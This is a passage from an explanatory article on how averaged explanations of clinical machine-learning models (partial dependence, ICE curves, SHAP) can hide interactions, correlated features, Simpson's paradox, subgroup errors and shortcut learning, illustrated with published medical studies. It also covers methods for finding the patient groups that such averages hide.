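Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves to deal with this. Each ICE curve shows how one patient's prediction would change with the feature if their other features stayed the same. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves.

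They first tested the idea on simulated data:

Y = 0.2 X₁ − 5 X₂ + 10 X₂ × [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

The features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the bracket equals 1 when X₃ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The slope of X₂ is therefore −5 in half the cases and +5 in the other half. A model trained on 1,000 such cases had an almost flat partial dependence curve for X₂, but its ICE curves clearly rose or fell.

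Goldstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from a clinical trial of 156 patients with depression, who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The model used the treatment and 37 other features to predict patients' scores on the Hamilton scale after 15 weeks, with lower scores meaning milder symptoms. The average curve for treatment was flat, but switching an individual patient from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, a range they call highly clinically significant. The model generally predicted lower scores with therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

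A flexible model fitted to 156 people can easily find differences that are only noise. To check for this, Goldstein and colleagues generated 19 datasets in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone, fitted the same kind of model to each, and placed the real plot among the other 19. They judged the real plot clearly identifiable, which would happen by luck one time in 20. This is fair evidence that the effect of treatment varies between patients, but much weaker evidence that marital status is the reason or that any one patient's line is right.

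### Interaction

Opposite effects are an extreme case of interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on the others. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, explain that a feature has no interactions if the model can be split into two parts:

prediction = h(this feature) + g(all other features)

When this is impossible, an average curve may fit few of the patients behind it, a problem they call aggregation bias. Suppose ibuprofen adds 1 point to the predicted risk of kidney injury for 80% of patients, and 16 points for the 20% who also take a diuretic and an ACE inhibitor (two common types of blood pressure medicine). The average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4 points overstates the effect fourfold for most patients and understates it fourfold for those taking all three drugs.

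ICE curves would show two bands of lines here, but not which feature separates them. An analyst has to guess the feature and color the lines by it, which gets harder when several features interact. The H-statistic measures how much of the variation in a model's predictions comes from one feature's interactions with all the others. It ranges from 0 to 1, but Herbinger and colleagues note that it is unclear what value counts as high.

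### Features that share or swap credit

Body mass index (BMI), waist size and weight all reflect body size. If body size moves a prediction by 0.06 and the explanation divides this equally among the three measurements, each gets 0.02. A sleep score that moves the prediction by 0.03 then ranks first, although body size moves it twice as much.

Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*, used data from 1,961 middle-aged and older people in Mexico to predict whether someone has a slow walk, a weak grip or poor balance. BMI ranked 12th of 20 features, but its rank was unstable, ranging mostly from 8th to 20th when they refitted the model 1,000 times on resampled data. They therefore also added up each person's attributions within groups of related features before averaging.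 The seven body measurements together scored 0.272, close to the 0.317 for age and sex, while BMI alone scored 0.043. The group score is more trustworthy, but it doesn't show which measurement the model used.

The order of features by importance can also change when developers retrain a model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 50 models on the same breast cancer data, changing only the random seed, and explained them on the same test patients. The order was unstable for 23% of the 435 pairs of features, and the least stable pair switched order about half the time.

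They also prove that the problem has no perfect solution. If two features carry nearly the same information, one good model may rely more on the first and an equally good one on the second. A ranking of the features must then change between the models, be wrong about one of them, or declare a tie. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting ties.

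Like SPVIM, such an average is better suited to studying the data than to explaining the one model a hospital uses. Suppose half the models give 0.10 to the perimeter of the cell nuclei and nothing to their area, and the other half do the reverse. The average gives 0.05 to each, which is wrong for every model.

### Reversal when groups are pooled

Suppose a model predicts death from pneumonia for 200 patients, and doctors gave a steroid mostly to the sickest:

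| | With steroid | Without steroid |
|---|---|---|
| Severe pneumonia | 30% (80 patients) | 40% (20 patients) |
| Mild pneumonia | 5% (20 patients) | 10% (80 patients) |
| All patients | 25% | 16% |

Among both severe and mild cases, patients who received the steroid have a lower predicted risk than those who didn't, by 10 points in severe cases and 5 in mild ones. Yet their average predicted risk across both groups is 9 points higher, because most of them were severely ill. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

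An explanation can depend on how the method treats the other features. A partial dependence plot shows the average predicted risk if all 200 patients received the steroid (17.5%) and if none did (25%), so the steroid lowers the predicted risk. A plot that compares the average predictions for patients who actually received the steroid and those who did not shows a higher risk with the steroid. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that this second kind of plot, like some Shapley values, can show an effect for a feature the model never uses.

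The same conflict arises between the two ways of filling in missing features for Shapley values. For a severely ill patient on the steroid, with all 200 patients as the reference, filling in the values independently gives the steroid −4 points. Filling them in from patients who share the known features gives it +1.25. A doctor who saw only the second number would think the model counts the steroid against the patient.

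The problem is worse if the model has no feature for severity, because it can then learn only the bottom row of the table. Every patient's ICE curve rises by the same 9 points, so the curves are parallel, and their direction is wrong for both groups. Finding the error requires getting the severity of each case from another source and comparing the groups.

### A disease with two forms

A disease-level average can be wrong about individual patients even if the model relies on sensible features for each of them. Suppose an ECG network has a single output for old heart attacks, whether they damaged the front or the lower wall of the heart. For the 60 patients with front-wall damage, leads V1 and V2 contribute 0.30 and leads II, III and aVF contribute nothing. For the 40 with lower-wall damage, the contributions are reversed.

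The average is 0.18 for the first set of leads and 0.12 for the second. It looks like the explanation of a patient with moderate damage to both walls, but none of the 100 patients has such damage. A cardiologist who compared this average with a real patient's explanation might conclude that the network had missed half of the evidence.

An error bar would not help much either. The standard deviation for V1 and V2 is 0.15, so a chart would show 0.18 ± 0.15. That suggests values spread around 0.18, when every value is either 0.30 or 0. Wagner and colleagues avoided the problem by combining the maps for the two locations separately, but that requires knowing the forms in advance. When they are not known, it is safer to show several real patients' explanations next to the average.

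### Comparing groups against one reference

The formula for a linear model shows why Padmanabhan and colleagues warn against comparing SHAP values across subgroups:

attribution = coefficient × (patient's value − reference average)

Suppose that each extra unit of systolic blood pressure adds 0.2 points to everyone's predicted risk. The average pressure is 120 in one clinic and 150 in another, and the reference is the combined average of 135. Blood pressure's average contribution is then −3 points in the first clinic and +3 in the second. The model applies the same coefficient in both clinics, but a reader could easily conclude from these averages that it treats blood pressure as protective in one and harmful in the other. If each clinic used its own average as the reference, both average contributions would be zero.

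Taking absolute values does not solve the problem. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of clean air for school children's vision health*, explained a model of eyesight in 29,971 Chinese schoolchildren and compared subgroups against the average prediction for all the children. About 70% were in primary school. The average predicted score was about 4.75 for primary students and 4.49 for older ones, where higher is better. If the type of school accounted for the whole gap of 0.26, its contribution would be about +0.08 for a primary student and −0.18 for an older one. The contribution is larger in absolute value for older students because they are a minority and so are further from the overall average, not because school type matters more for them.

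A group with more older students will therefore tend to have a higher average importance for school type. Chen and colleagues found an importance of about 0.16 among children with high myopia (severe short-sightedness) and 0.11 among those with milder myopia. High myopia becomes more common with age, as they point out, so the difference may mostly reflect the ages of the children in each group.

A better way to compare how a model treats two groups is to change the feature within each group and see how the predictions respond. Chen and colleagues also did this, by having the model predict eyesight with cleaner air for every student. Predicted eyesight improved by about 0.09 among primary students and 0.04 overall. This comparison does not depend on a reference, but the two figures are hard to reconcile. Because 70% of the children are in primary school, an overall improvement of 0.04 would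 require the older students' predictions to get worse by about 0.08, unless the figures come from different samples.

A shared reference is still the right choice for explaining why one group has higher predictions than another, but not for checking whether the model uses a feature differently in the two groups.

### Displays that keep the spread

The simplest improvement is to report a measure of spread next to each average. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the typical deviation of individual effects from the average effect:

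spread = √[ average of (individual effect − average effect)² ]

For the blood thinner, the average is 0.015 and the spread is 0.065, more than four times as large. If the length of the operation raises everyone's risk by the same 0.02, its spread is zero. The software package *Effector* (2024) uses this kind of score to decide whether one average curve is enough. But a large effect in 50 patients and a moderate one in 500 can give the same score, so it works best as a signal to look at the individual effects.

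| Display | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Average with a measure of spread | How much the effects vary | Which patients differ, and whether they form groups |
| Beeswarm plot | Rare large effects and their direction | Small groups among many dots, and which features interact |
| Shapley values plotted against the feature's value | Different effects at the same value | The separate contribution of each interacting feature |
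| ICE curves | Opposite and unusual responses | Readability with many patients, and the reason the lines differ |

Goldstein and colleagues suggest several ways to make ICE curves easier to read. Starting every curve at the same height removes differences in overall risk, leaving only differences in the feature's effect. Plotting each curve's slope shows where the effects diverge.

Individual conditional expectation plots draw a line for each patient and mark the patient's real value with a dot, because the rest of the line is hypothetical. In a model of diabetes among 332 Pima Indians, thicker skin on the upper arm (a sign of obesity) greatly raised the predicted risk for some people and hardly changed it for others. The steepest lines belonged mainly to younger people, and the dots showed that the steep parts were extrapolation. Accumulated local effects plots reduce extrapolation by changing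 each patient's value only slightly, and *RHALE* (2023) extends them to show how much the effects vary between patients.

### Are averages safe if the model is nearly additive?

Many clinical models may not need interactions. Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues compared logistic regression with eight other types of model, including several that can learn interactions, and none did better. Adding two interaction terms to the regression left its AUROC at 0.751. Molnar and colleagues cite studies of heart disease and fetal growth in which logistic regression also matched or beat more complex models. They recommend starting with simple models, partly because the average curves of an additive model cannot mask interactions.

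An additive model has no interactions between features, so every patient's individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve for a feature has the same shape. The average curve therefore shows how changing that feature would affect any patient's prediction, because there are no opposing effects to cancel out in the average.

An average curve can be right for every patient only on the scale where the model is additive, which for logistic regression is log-odds. A feature that doubles the odds raises one patient's risk from 2% to about 4% and another's from 50% to 67%. An average curve drawn in percentage points would be wrong for both.

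The other problems remain even if the model is perfectly additive. A rare feature still gets a low average, as in the creatinine example, which used a logistic regression. Correlated features still share credit, as BMI did. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that Shapley methods that assume independent features can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model, if the aim is to account for the correlations. The blood pressure example also used a linear model, and the steroid model without severity had only one feature.

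"Nearly additive" can also be misleading, because it usually describes the average patient. On the general ward in the toy infection model, interaction accounts for only 13% of the variation in predictions, measured by the H-statistic. Adding up the average effects of age and lactate gives a prediction within about 5 percentage points of the model's for 95 of the 100 patients. For the 5 older patients with high lactate, it gives 33% when the model predicts 45%. A developer who says a model is nearly additive should therefore report the largest error for any patient as well as the average error.

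## Which failures in patient groups can good averages hide?

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients who all have a disease. It detects 95% of the cases in one group of 950 patients, but only 40% in the other 50. Its overall sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, is:

(950 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.40) / 1,000 = 92.25%

Even if the model missed all 50 patients in the small group, its overall sensitivity would be 90.25%. A hospital that saw only that figure would have little reason to look for those patients.

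A good average can hide three kinds of failure in a patient group. The model may make more errors for that group, it may rely on a shortcut, or its explanations may describe the model less accurately. Each failure can occur without the others. For example, a shortcut can make the model more accurate for patients who have the feature it relies on, while causing errors for patients who don't.

### Errors in groups that nobody labelled

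*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognized subsets of cases. A "lung cancer" label, for example, covers solid and partly solid tumors, whether near the center of the lung or near its edge. If the test set has only the broad label, nobody can calculate how well the model detects each kind.

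One example is a network that finds hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted 643 fractures by location and appearance. The network detected 98.1% of them overall, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of the "cervical" ones, which are in the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures were 13% of the total but about 7 of the roughly 12 that the network missed. The estimate for subtle fractures is rough because there were only 38, but these are probably the fractures doctors most need help finding.

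A low score for a group can also come from bad labels. On a set of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, a network had an AUROC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal, so some of the network's apparent errors may have been correct.

The best-known case concerns pneumothorax, in which air around a lung makes it collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays. When a radiologist reviewed its errors, many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set:

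| | AUROC for pneumothorax |
|---|---|
| All cases | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whose doctors had already found and treated the pneumothorax. The network was worst at finding the untreated patients, who needed it most because a pneumothorax can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

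Newer models have the same weakness. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on X-rays paired with text, such as radiologists' reports. Five of them detected pneumothorax better when there was a drain, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, did not, but it had done no better than chance on pneumothorax in another dataset, so this is weak evidence that it avoids the problem.

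Hospitals usually look for such gaps by comparing groups defined in their records, but those groups may not capture the differences that matter. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognize enlarged hearts, using 223,228 X-rays with over 80 recorded traits. Sensitivity ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 across 17 groups defined by traits such as age, sex, race and X-ray view, but from 0.10 to 0.98 across 15 groups that an algorithm found. The algorithm's groups were more closely associated with how the X-ray was taken than with demographics, so an audit by age, sex and race could easily miss them.

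However, the wider range comes partly from the method. The algorithm formed the groups from the network's own predictions, and a group of patients with high scores will naturally have high sensitivity and low specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the model clears). In the group with a sensitivity of 0.98, specificity was 0.02, so the network was reporting an enlarged heart in nearly everyone. The group with a sensitivity of 0.10, in which men and people with a high body mass index were overrepresented, is harder to explain this way. The network was also worse at ranking these patients, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.86 overall.

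Even basic comparisons between patient groups are often missing. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which age subgroups were reported for fewer than 19% of devices and race or ethnicity for fewer than 4%.

### Sick patients whom the model calls healthy

Networks can also make more errors in some groups that hospitals do record. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three public datasets and on a combined set of 707,626 X-rays from 129,819 patients. The paper defines the underdiagnosis rate as the share of sick patients whom a network labels "no finding", meaning no sign of disease. If a hospital used such a network to decide whom doctors see first, these patients would wait longer.

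The average AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86, depending on the dataset. In the MIMIC-CXR dataset, from a Boston hospital, the network more often underdiagnosed women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women, whom the network underdiagnosed more often than white women.

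In ChestX-ray14, by contrast, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. Few patients in the test set were over 80, and the data come from a research hospital that admits people only if they have an illness under study. The most affected group may therefore differ between datasets.

The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the networks selectively label these patients healthy, because random errors would raise both rates. But the same pattern could arise if disease is less common in some groups than in others. If a network learns that young people are sick less often, it will tend to give them lower scores. With one threshold for everyone, it will then miss more disease among the young and raise fewer false alarms.

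How common disease is also affects which group appears to be worse off. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 patients:

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 300 | 700 |
| Sick patients whom the model calls healthy | 90 (30%) | 140 (20%) |
| Healthy patients whom the model calls healthy | 560 (80%) | 210 (70%) |
| Share of "healthy" results that are wrong | 14% | 40% |

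Sick patients are more likely to be missed if they are young, but a "healthy" result is much less reliable for older patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same kind of reversal. Their networks were more likely to miss disease in women and younger patients, but a "no finding" result was more reliable for these groups than for men and older patients. When disease is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model cannot equalize underdiagnosis, false alarms and the reliability of "healthy" results all at once. The researchers prioritize underdiagnosis because it can delay treatment, and argue that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even if disease is rarer in one group. This is reasonable for triage, since a missed diagnosis harms a sick 19-year-old just as much when most people that age are healthy.

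The labels are also uncertain, because software extracted them from clinical records and nobody had checked whether the software was equally accurate for every group. If radiologists had missed disease more often in some patients, the labels would repeat their mistakes, and the measured rates could be too high or too low.

A hospital could equalize underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each group, but this could create large differences in false alarms between groups. The hospital would also need to know each patient's group. The right threshold is hard to estimate for small groups, such as young Hispanic women with Medicaid.

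Later studies also found gaps, but not always for the same groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* also used MIMIC X-rays and found a gap of about 20 percentage points in underdiagnosis between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Sourget and colleagues found clear gaps by age in their six models. Gaps by sex and race were smaller, except for Asian patients, but the data included few Asian patients with each disease. *One Size Fits None* (2025) reports worse performance for older patients, some ethnic groups and patients with poor-quality data. It recommends that models come with something like a drug's package insert, listing performance by subgroup and warning about groups that are probably underrepresented in the training data, but says this transparency must not become an excuse for using an unfair model.

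### Correct answers for the wrong reason

The pneumothorax results suggest that the networks rely on drains, but don't prove it, because patients with and without drains may also differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. Kina and Petersen (2026) tested this more directly in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They trained networks on data in which 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the others did not, then tested them on two sets of X-rays. In the first set, every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did, and a standard network had an AUROC of 0.995. In the second, only the patients without a pneumothorax had drains, and the AUROC fell to 0.23. When a patient with a pneumothorax was compared with one who had only a drain, the network gave the higher score to the patient with the drain 77% of the time.

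*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) found signs of the same shortcut inside one of the six models that Sourget and colleagues tested. Small classifiers attached to successive parts of the network show how its confidence develops. Among patients without a pneumothorax, the network's final confidence that they had one was higher for those with a drain.

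Kina and Petersen also propose a repair. They argue that the network has learned a different starting probability for each group, because a pneumothorax is much more common among patients with drains. The repair adjusts the scores as if it were equally common in both groups. For a shared prevalence of 50%, the formula is:

new odds = old odds × (1 − p) / p

Here p is the prevalence in the patient's own group. Suppose p is 75% for patients with a drain and 25% for those without. A score of 70% for a patient with a drain then becomes 44%, and a score of 40% for a patient without one becomes 67%, so the second patient now ranks higher.

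The researchers fitted the adjustment to validation data, and the AUROC became 0.73 in both test sets. The network had therefore learned real signs of pneumothorax, which its reliance on the drain had masked. The fall from 0.995 to 0.73 shows how much of the earlier score came from the shortcut. However, the adjustment works only if the software is told whether each patient has a drain, and the researchers tested it on only 100 images.

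A shortcut can also come from how researchers assemble a dataset. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated the kind of model that many groups published early in the pandemic. The 408 Covid-19 X-rays came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 others came from ChestX-ray14, so every systematic difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that this lets a model "learn to recognize datasets" instead of the disease.

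The models performed very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Simpler models did no better, and using stricter labels, which counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19, didn't help either.

Heat maps highlighted the text markers and shoulder positions that Grote describes, and DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of these features by editing images. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the markers that label the patient's left or right side. Putting the marker from the Covid-19 image on the other patient's X-ray multiplied that patient's predicted odds of Covid-19 by about a million. Putting the other patient's marker on the Covid-19 image divided the predicted odds by about 280. Both changes were larger than those from at least 99% of 1,000 swaps of random patches. This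 is much stronger evidence than the heat map alone that the markers affected the predictions, though it comes from a single pair of images.

Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether networks could distinguish Covid-19 X-rays from others by sharpness or contrast alone. They could in COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues had also trained models on X-rays from a single region of Spain, and the models still did poorly on data from elsewhere.

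Skin images contain similar clues. Clinicians often place a ruler beside a lesion that worries them, so a ruler in the image predicts cancer. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) reports that one earlier classifier beat a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance even though researchers had erased the lesions from its training images. *CAMEO* uses heat maps to correct such shortcuts. The software estimates where the lesion is, replaces the surrounding skin with synthetic skin of various tones, and retrains the network on the altered images. This cut errors caused by changing the background almost fourfold without lowering accuracy. The synthetic skin tones did not have to be realistic, because the benefit came from breaking the link between background and diagnosis. The benefit for darker-skinned patients is less clear, because the test set for them contained only 100 images.

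### Explanations that fit one group better

Even if a model is equally accurate for two groups, its explanations may be less accurate for one of them. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this with explanation methods that imitate a model, and measured how closely the imitations matched the model (their fidelity) separately for each group. They used LIME, SHAP and two kinds of surrogate model to explain a neural network and a logistic regression on each of four datasets.

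The largest gap was 21 percentage points, between LIME's average fidelity and its fidelity for the worst-served racial group, but this was for predictions of whether law students would pass the bar exam. The only medical dataset covered 21,139 intensive care patients, with death as the outcome, and the researchers compared men and women. The gap in fidelity was never more than about 2 points when measured by accuracy. When measured by AUROC, which is how well the imitation separates the patients the model predicts will die from the rest, the gap was usually 3 points or less, but it reached 8.1 for a small decision tree imitating the logistic regression.

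The two measures can differ so much because the models predict that most patients will survive. A tree that does the same agrees with the model most of the time, even if it is poor at identifying the women the model predicts will die. A doctor would most want these predictions of death explained.

SHAP had no gap when it used all the features, because its attributions add up to the model's prediction by design. This is weak evidence that the attributions are faithful, since many different sets of attributions can add up to the same number. Gaps appeared when SHAP used fewer features, which matters because a hospital screen may show only the top few.

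Attempts to close the gaps only partly succeeded. Giving more weight to cases where LIME had imitated the model badly helped on three of the four datasets when the model was a neural network. Balancing the number of men and women used to train the decision trees looked promising for the intensive care network but substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest. A vendor should therefore measure fidelity in each group instead of assuming that balanced data will equalize it.

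Explanations with equal fidelity across groups may still not be equally useful. Popoola and Sheppard (*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026) argue that equal treatment in the attributions is necessary but not sufficient for all groups to be able to understand and act on explanations.

### Why attributions cannot show an error rate

Comparing average explanations between groups cannot by itself reveal errors, because neither attributions nor the dataset-level summaries built from them use the patients' outcomes.

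Suppose the toy infection model scores 100 patients on each of two wards. All 200 are over 75 and have high lactate, and the model predicts a 45% risk of death for each of them. On one ward, 45 patients die. On the other, which treats people with organ transplants, 70 die. The model badly underestimates the risk on the transplant ward, but all 200 explanations are identical, so no average or plot of them could reveal this.

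Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, found something similar in real data. They trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, using 90,595 photographs of the retina. They compared the average heat maps of five ethnic groups on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Each group's average similarity to the others was between 0.89 and 0.92 with one heat map method and between 0.85 and 0.88 with another. Yet the network detected 77% of cases among patients of Indian origin and only 54% among white patients.

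The comparison used only patients whom the network had classified correctly, so it left out the 46% of white patients with the disease whom the network missed. Djoumessi and Berens chose this to compare how the network reaches correct classifications, and they acknowledge that this leaves its failures unexplored. Including the missed patients would show what the network responded to in their images, but counting the misses would still require the correct diagnoses.

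The similar averages also hid a lot of variation among individual maps, which scored only 0.53 to 0.57 when compared with their own group's average. The maps had just 16 by 16 squares, so they could have missed differences in how the network responded to small lesions.

### What explanations found that accuracy missed

Attributions can help find errors if they divide up the model's error instead of its prediction. Lundberg and colleagues tried this with a model that predicts how long a hospital procedure will take, using 2,185 features from 147,000 procedures. For each procedure, the calculation is:

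error = average error + Σ contribution of each feature to the error

The researchers trained the model on the first year of data and simulated its use over the next three years. A feature with a negative contribution made the prediction more accurate, and one with a positive contribution made it less accurate.

To imitate a common kind of software bug, the researchers deliberately exchanged the labels of two operating rooms, numbers 6 and 13, in the final third of the data. The problem wasn't visible in the model's overall error, but it was obvious in a plot of how much the room 6 feature contributed to that error.

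The overall figure hid the swap because most procedures took place elsewhere. If, say, 3% of procedures were in the two rooms and their average error rose by a fifth, the overall error would rise by 0.6%, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary fluctuations.

The same method revealed two real problems that nobody had known about. The general anesthesia feature briefly made predictions much worse, which the researchers traced to a temporary configuration problem in the electronic records. A feature for atrial fibrillation improved predictions at first but gradually came to make them worse. New technology and staffing changes had altered how long it took to treat this condition with ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue.

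This kind of monitoring needs known outcomes. A hospital knows how long an operation took as soon as it ends, but may wait months to learn whether a scan missed a cancer. With thousands of features, some plots will also change by chance. If no feature identifies the affected patients, for example because nobody recorded their chest drains, the model's errors on them may be spread over several other features.

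Explanations can also expose a problem that outcomes do not, as the Covid-19 study shows. Testing a model at another hospital is the usual way to detect a shortcut, but some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in both datasets, patients were positioned differently in Covid-19 X-rays than in other X-rays. Networks could also recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, almost as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. A model that used these clues could keep part of its accuracy at a new hospital without recognizing the disease.

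The researchers estimate that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of Covid-19, though they did not measure that share directly. Even good accuracy at the second hospital would not have ruled out these shortcuts. The researchers used heat maps to identify possible shortcuts, then confirmed that the models used them by editing the images.

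## How can the affected groups be found?

Methods for finding affected groups differ mainly in how much an auditor has to know in advance. An auditor who suspects that a model does badly in older patients only has to compare its performance across age groups. An auditor with no specific suspicion can use software to search for patients whom the model treats differently or gets wrong, but the findings are harder to interpret and more likely to be due to chance.

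### Groups chosen in advance

The simplest method is to list the groups before looking at any results. Huang, Yi and colleagues (2026) do this well in *CONTEXT-PCa*, the protocol for a study of AI that detects prostate cancer on MRI scans. They want to know whether a model that sees only the scan improves when it also receives clinical information, such as age and blood tests. They will compare the two versions in groups defined by 24 variables, including age, ethnicity, family history and the strength of the scanner's magnet, under these rules:

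- They fix the cut-off points before analyzing the test set. They use clinical thresholds where these exist, and otherwise divide a separate set of patients into thirds.
- Patients for whom nobody recorded a variable form their own group, because the reason for the gap may matter.
- If a group has fewer than 30 scans with cancer or 30 without, they merge it with a neighboring group, or only describe it if it has no neighbor.
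- They report every group, with a confidence interval for the difference between the two versions, and estimate whether that difference varies from group to group.
- They treat all these results as exploratory and will not use them to support the study's main claim.

Even 30 cancers give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If a model detects 27 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%.

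One of the 24 variables is the scan-only model's score. Huang and colleagues warn that this model will look worse within each score group than overall, because scans with similar scores are harder to rank. The same caution applies to any group that software forms from a model's predictions.

The protocol calls for Shapley values only for the test set as a whole. A hospital could easily add values for each group, using a reference from within that group so that the attributions don't just reflect how the group differs from everyone else.

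Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) report explanations by group in *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, but a hospital could not rely on their results to decide which patients need more caution. They trained separate sepsis models for 27 groups of patients with different chronic illnesses, then plotted Shapley values for only the ten combinations of group and model with the best scores. The plots therefore leave out the groups where the models did worst. Patients could belong to several groups, the definitions of all 27 no longer exist, and there are no confidence intervals. Some measurements may also date from after the sepsis diagnosis. Wu and colleagues disclose all of these limitations.

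A list of groups made in advance misses any that nobody thought of. It also tends to miss combinations, such as older men with a particular kind of scan. The 24 variables in the prostate study form 276 pairs, and most of the resulting groups would be too small to analyze.

### Splitting patients where an effect changes

Regional effect methods, such as Herbinger and colleagues' REPID and GADGET, need a list of features but not of groups. They search for the point at which a feature starts to affect predictions differently and split the patients there.

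REPID starts with the patients' ICE curves for one feature. It moves the curves to the same average height, so that only their shapes differ, and measures how widely they spread around the group's average curve:

spread = Σ (patient's curve − average curve)²

The sum runs over all patients and all values of the feature. The software then tries splitting the patients by each of the other features, keeps the split that leaves the least spread within the two groups, and repeats the process in each group.

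In the ibuprofen example, the effect averages 4 points but is 16 for the 20 patients in 100 who also take a diuretic and an ACE inhibitor, and 1 for the rest. If we apply the formula to these effects instead of whole curves, the spread is 80 × 3² + 20 × 12² = 3,600. Suppose 40 patients take a diuretic, including all 20 who take both drugs. Splitting by diuretic leaves 60 patients with identical effects and 40 whose effects average 8.5 points, so the spread falls to 40 × 7.5² = 2,250. Splitting those 40 by ACE inhibitor reduces it to zero, because each patient's effect now equals the average for their group in all three groups.

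GADGET does this for several features at once, so that one set of groups works for all of them. It can also use Shapley values or accumulated local effects in place of ICE curves.

The main advantage of these methods is that they define each group by a rule. A pharmacist can understand "takes a diuretic and an ACE inhibitor" and look for such patients in another hospital's records.

Because the software splits patients by one feature at a time, it can miss a group that can be identified only by a combination of features. Suppose a drug has a large effect only in patients who have exactly one of two traits, and each trait is present in half of the patients, independently of the other. Splitting by either trait produces two groups in which half of the patients still have the large effect, the same proportion as before, so the software may stop searching before it combines the traits.

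A split also doesn't mean that the model is wrong. In the mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues, a regional method would probably split the effect of blood pressure by age, and high blood pressure may really be more dangerous at a young age. A more serious problem is that a model can be wrong without producing a split. The steroid model without a feature for severity has parallel curves, so a regional method would find nothing to split, although the direction of the effect is wrong for everyone.

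### Grouping patients by their explanations

Clustering algorithms group similar patients without anyone having to specify a feature of interest. But when ordinary clustering is used on health records, the result depends on the units of measurement. A difference of 10 kilograms may count as much as a difference of 10 years, and features unrelated to the disease also affect the result.

Lundberg and colleagues avoid both problems by clustering patients on their Shapley values instead of their original data. These values are all in the units of the prediction, and they are close to zero for features the model doesn't use. They call this supervised clustering, because the model has learned from outcomes which features matter. In their mortality data, it grouped people who had similar predicted risks for similar reasons. It would probably also separate the frequently admitted patient from the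 cancer patient in the readmission example.

A related method finds the directions in which the explanations vary most. For the kidney data, two stood out, one mostly following creatinine in the blood and the other protein in the urine. Doctors already measure both, because each can identify at-risk patients whom the other would miss. The same analysis of the raw data did not show this pattern clearly.

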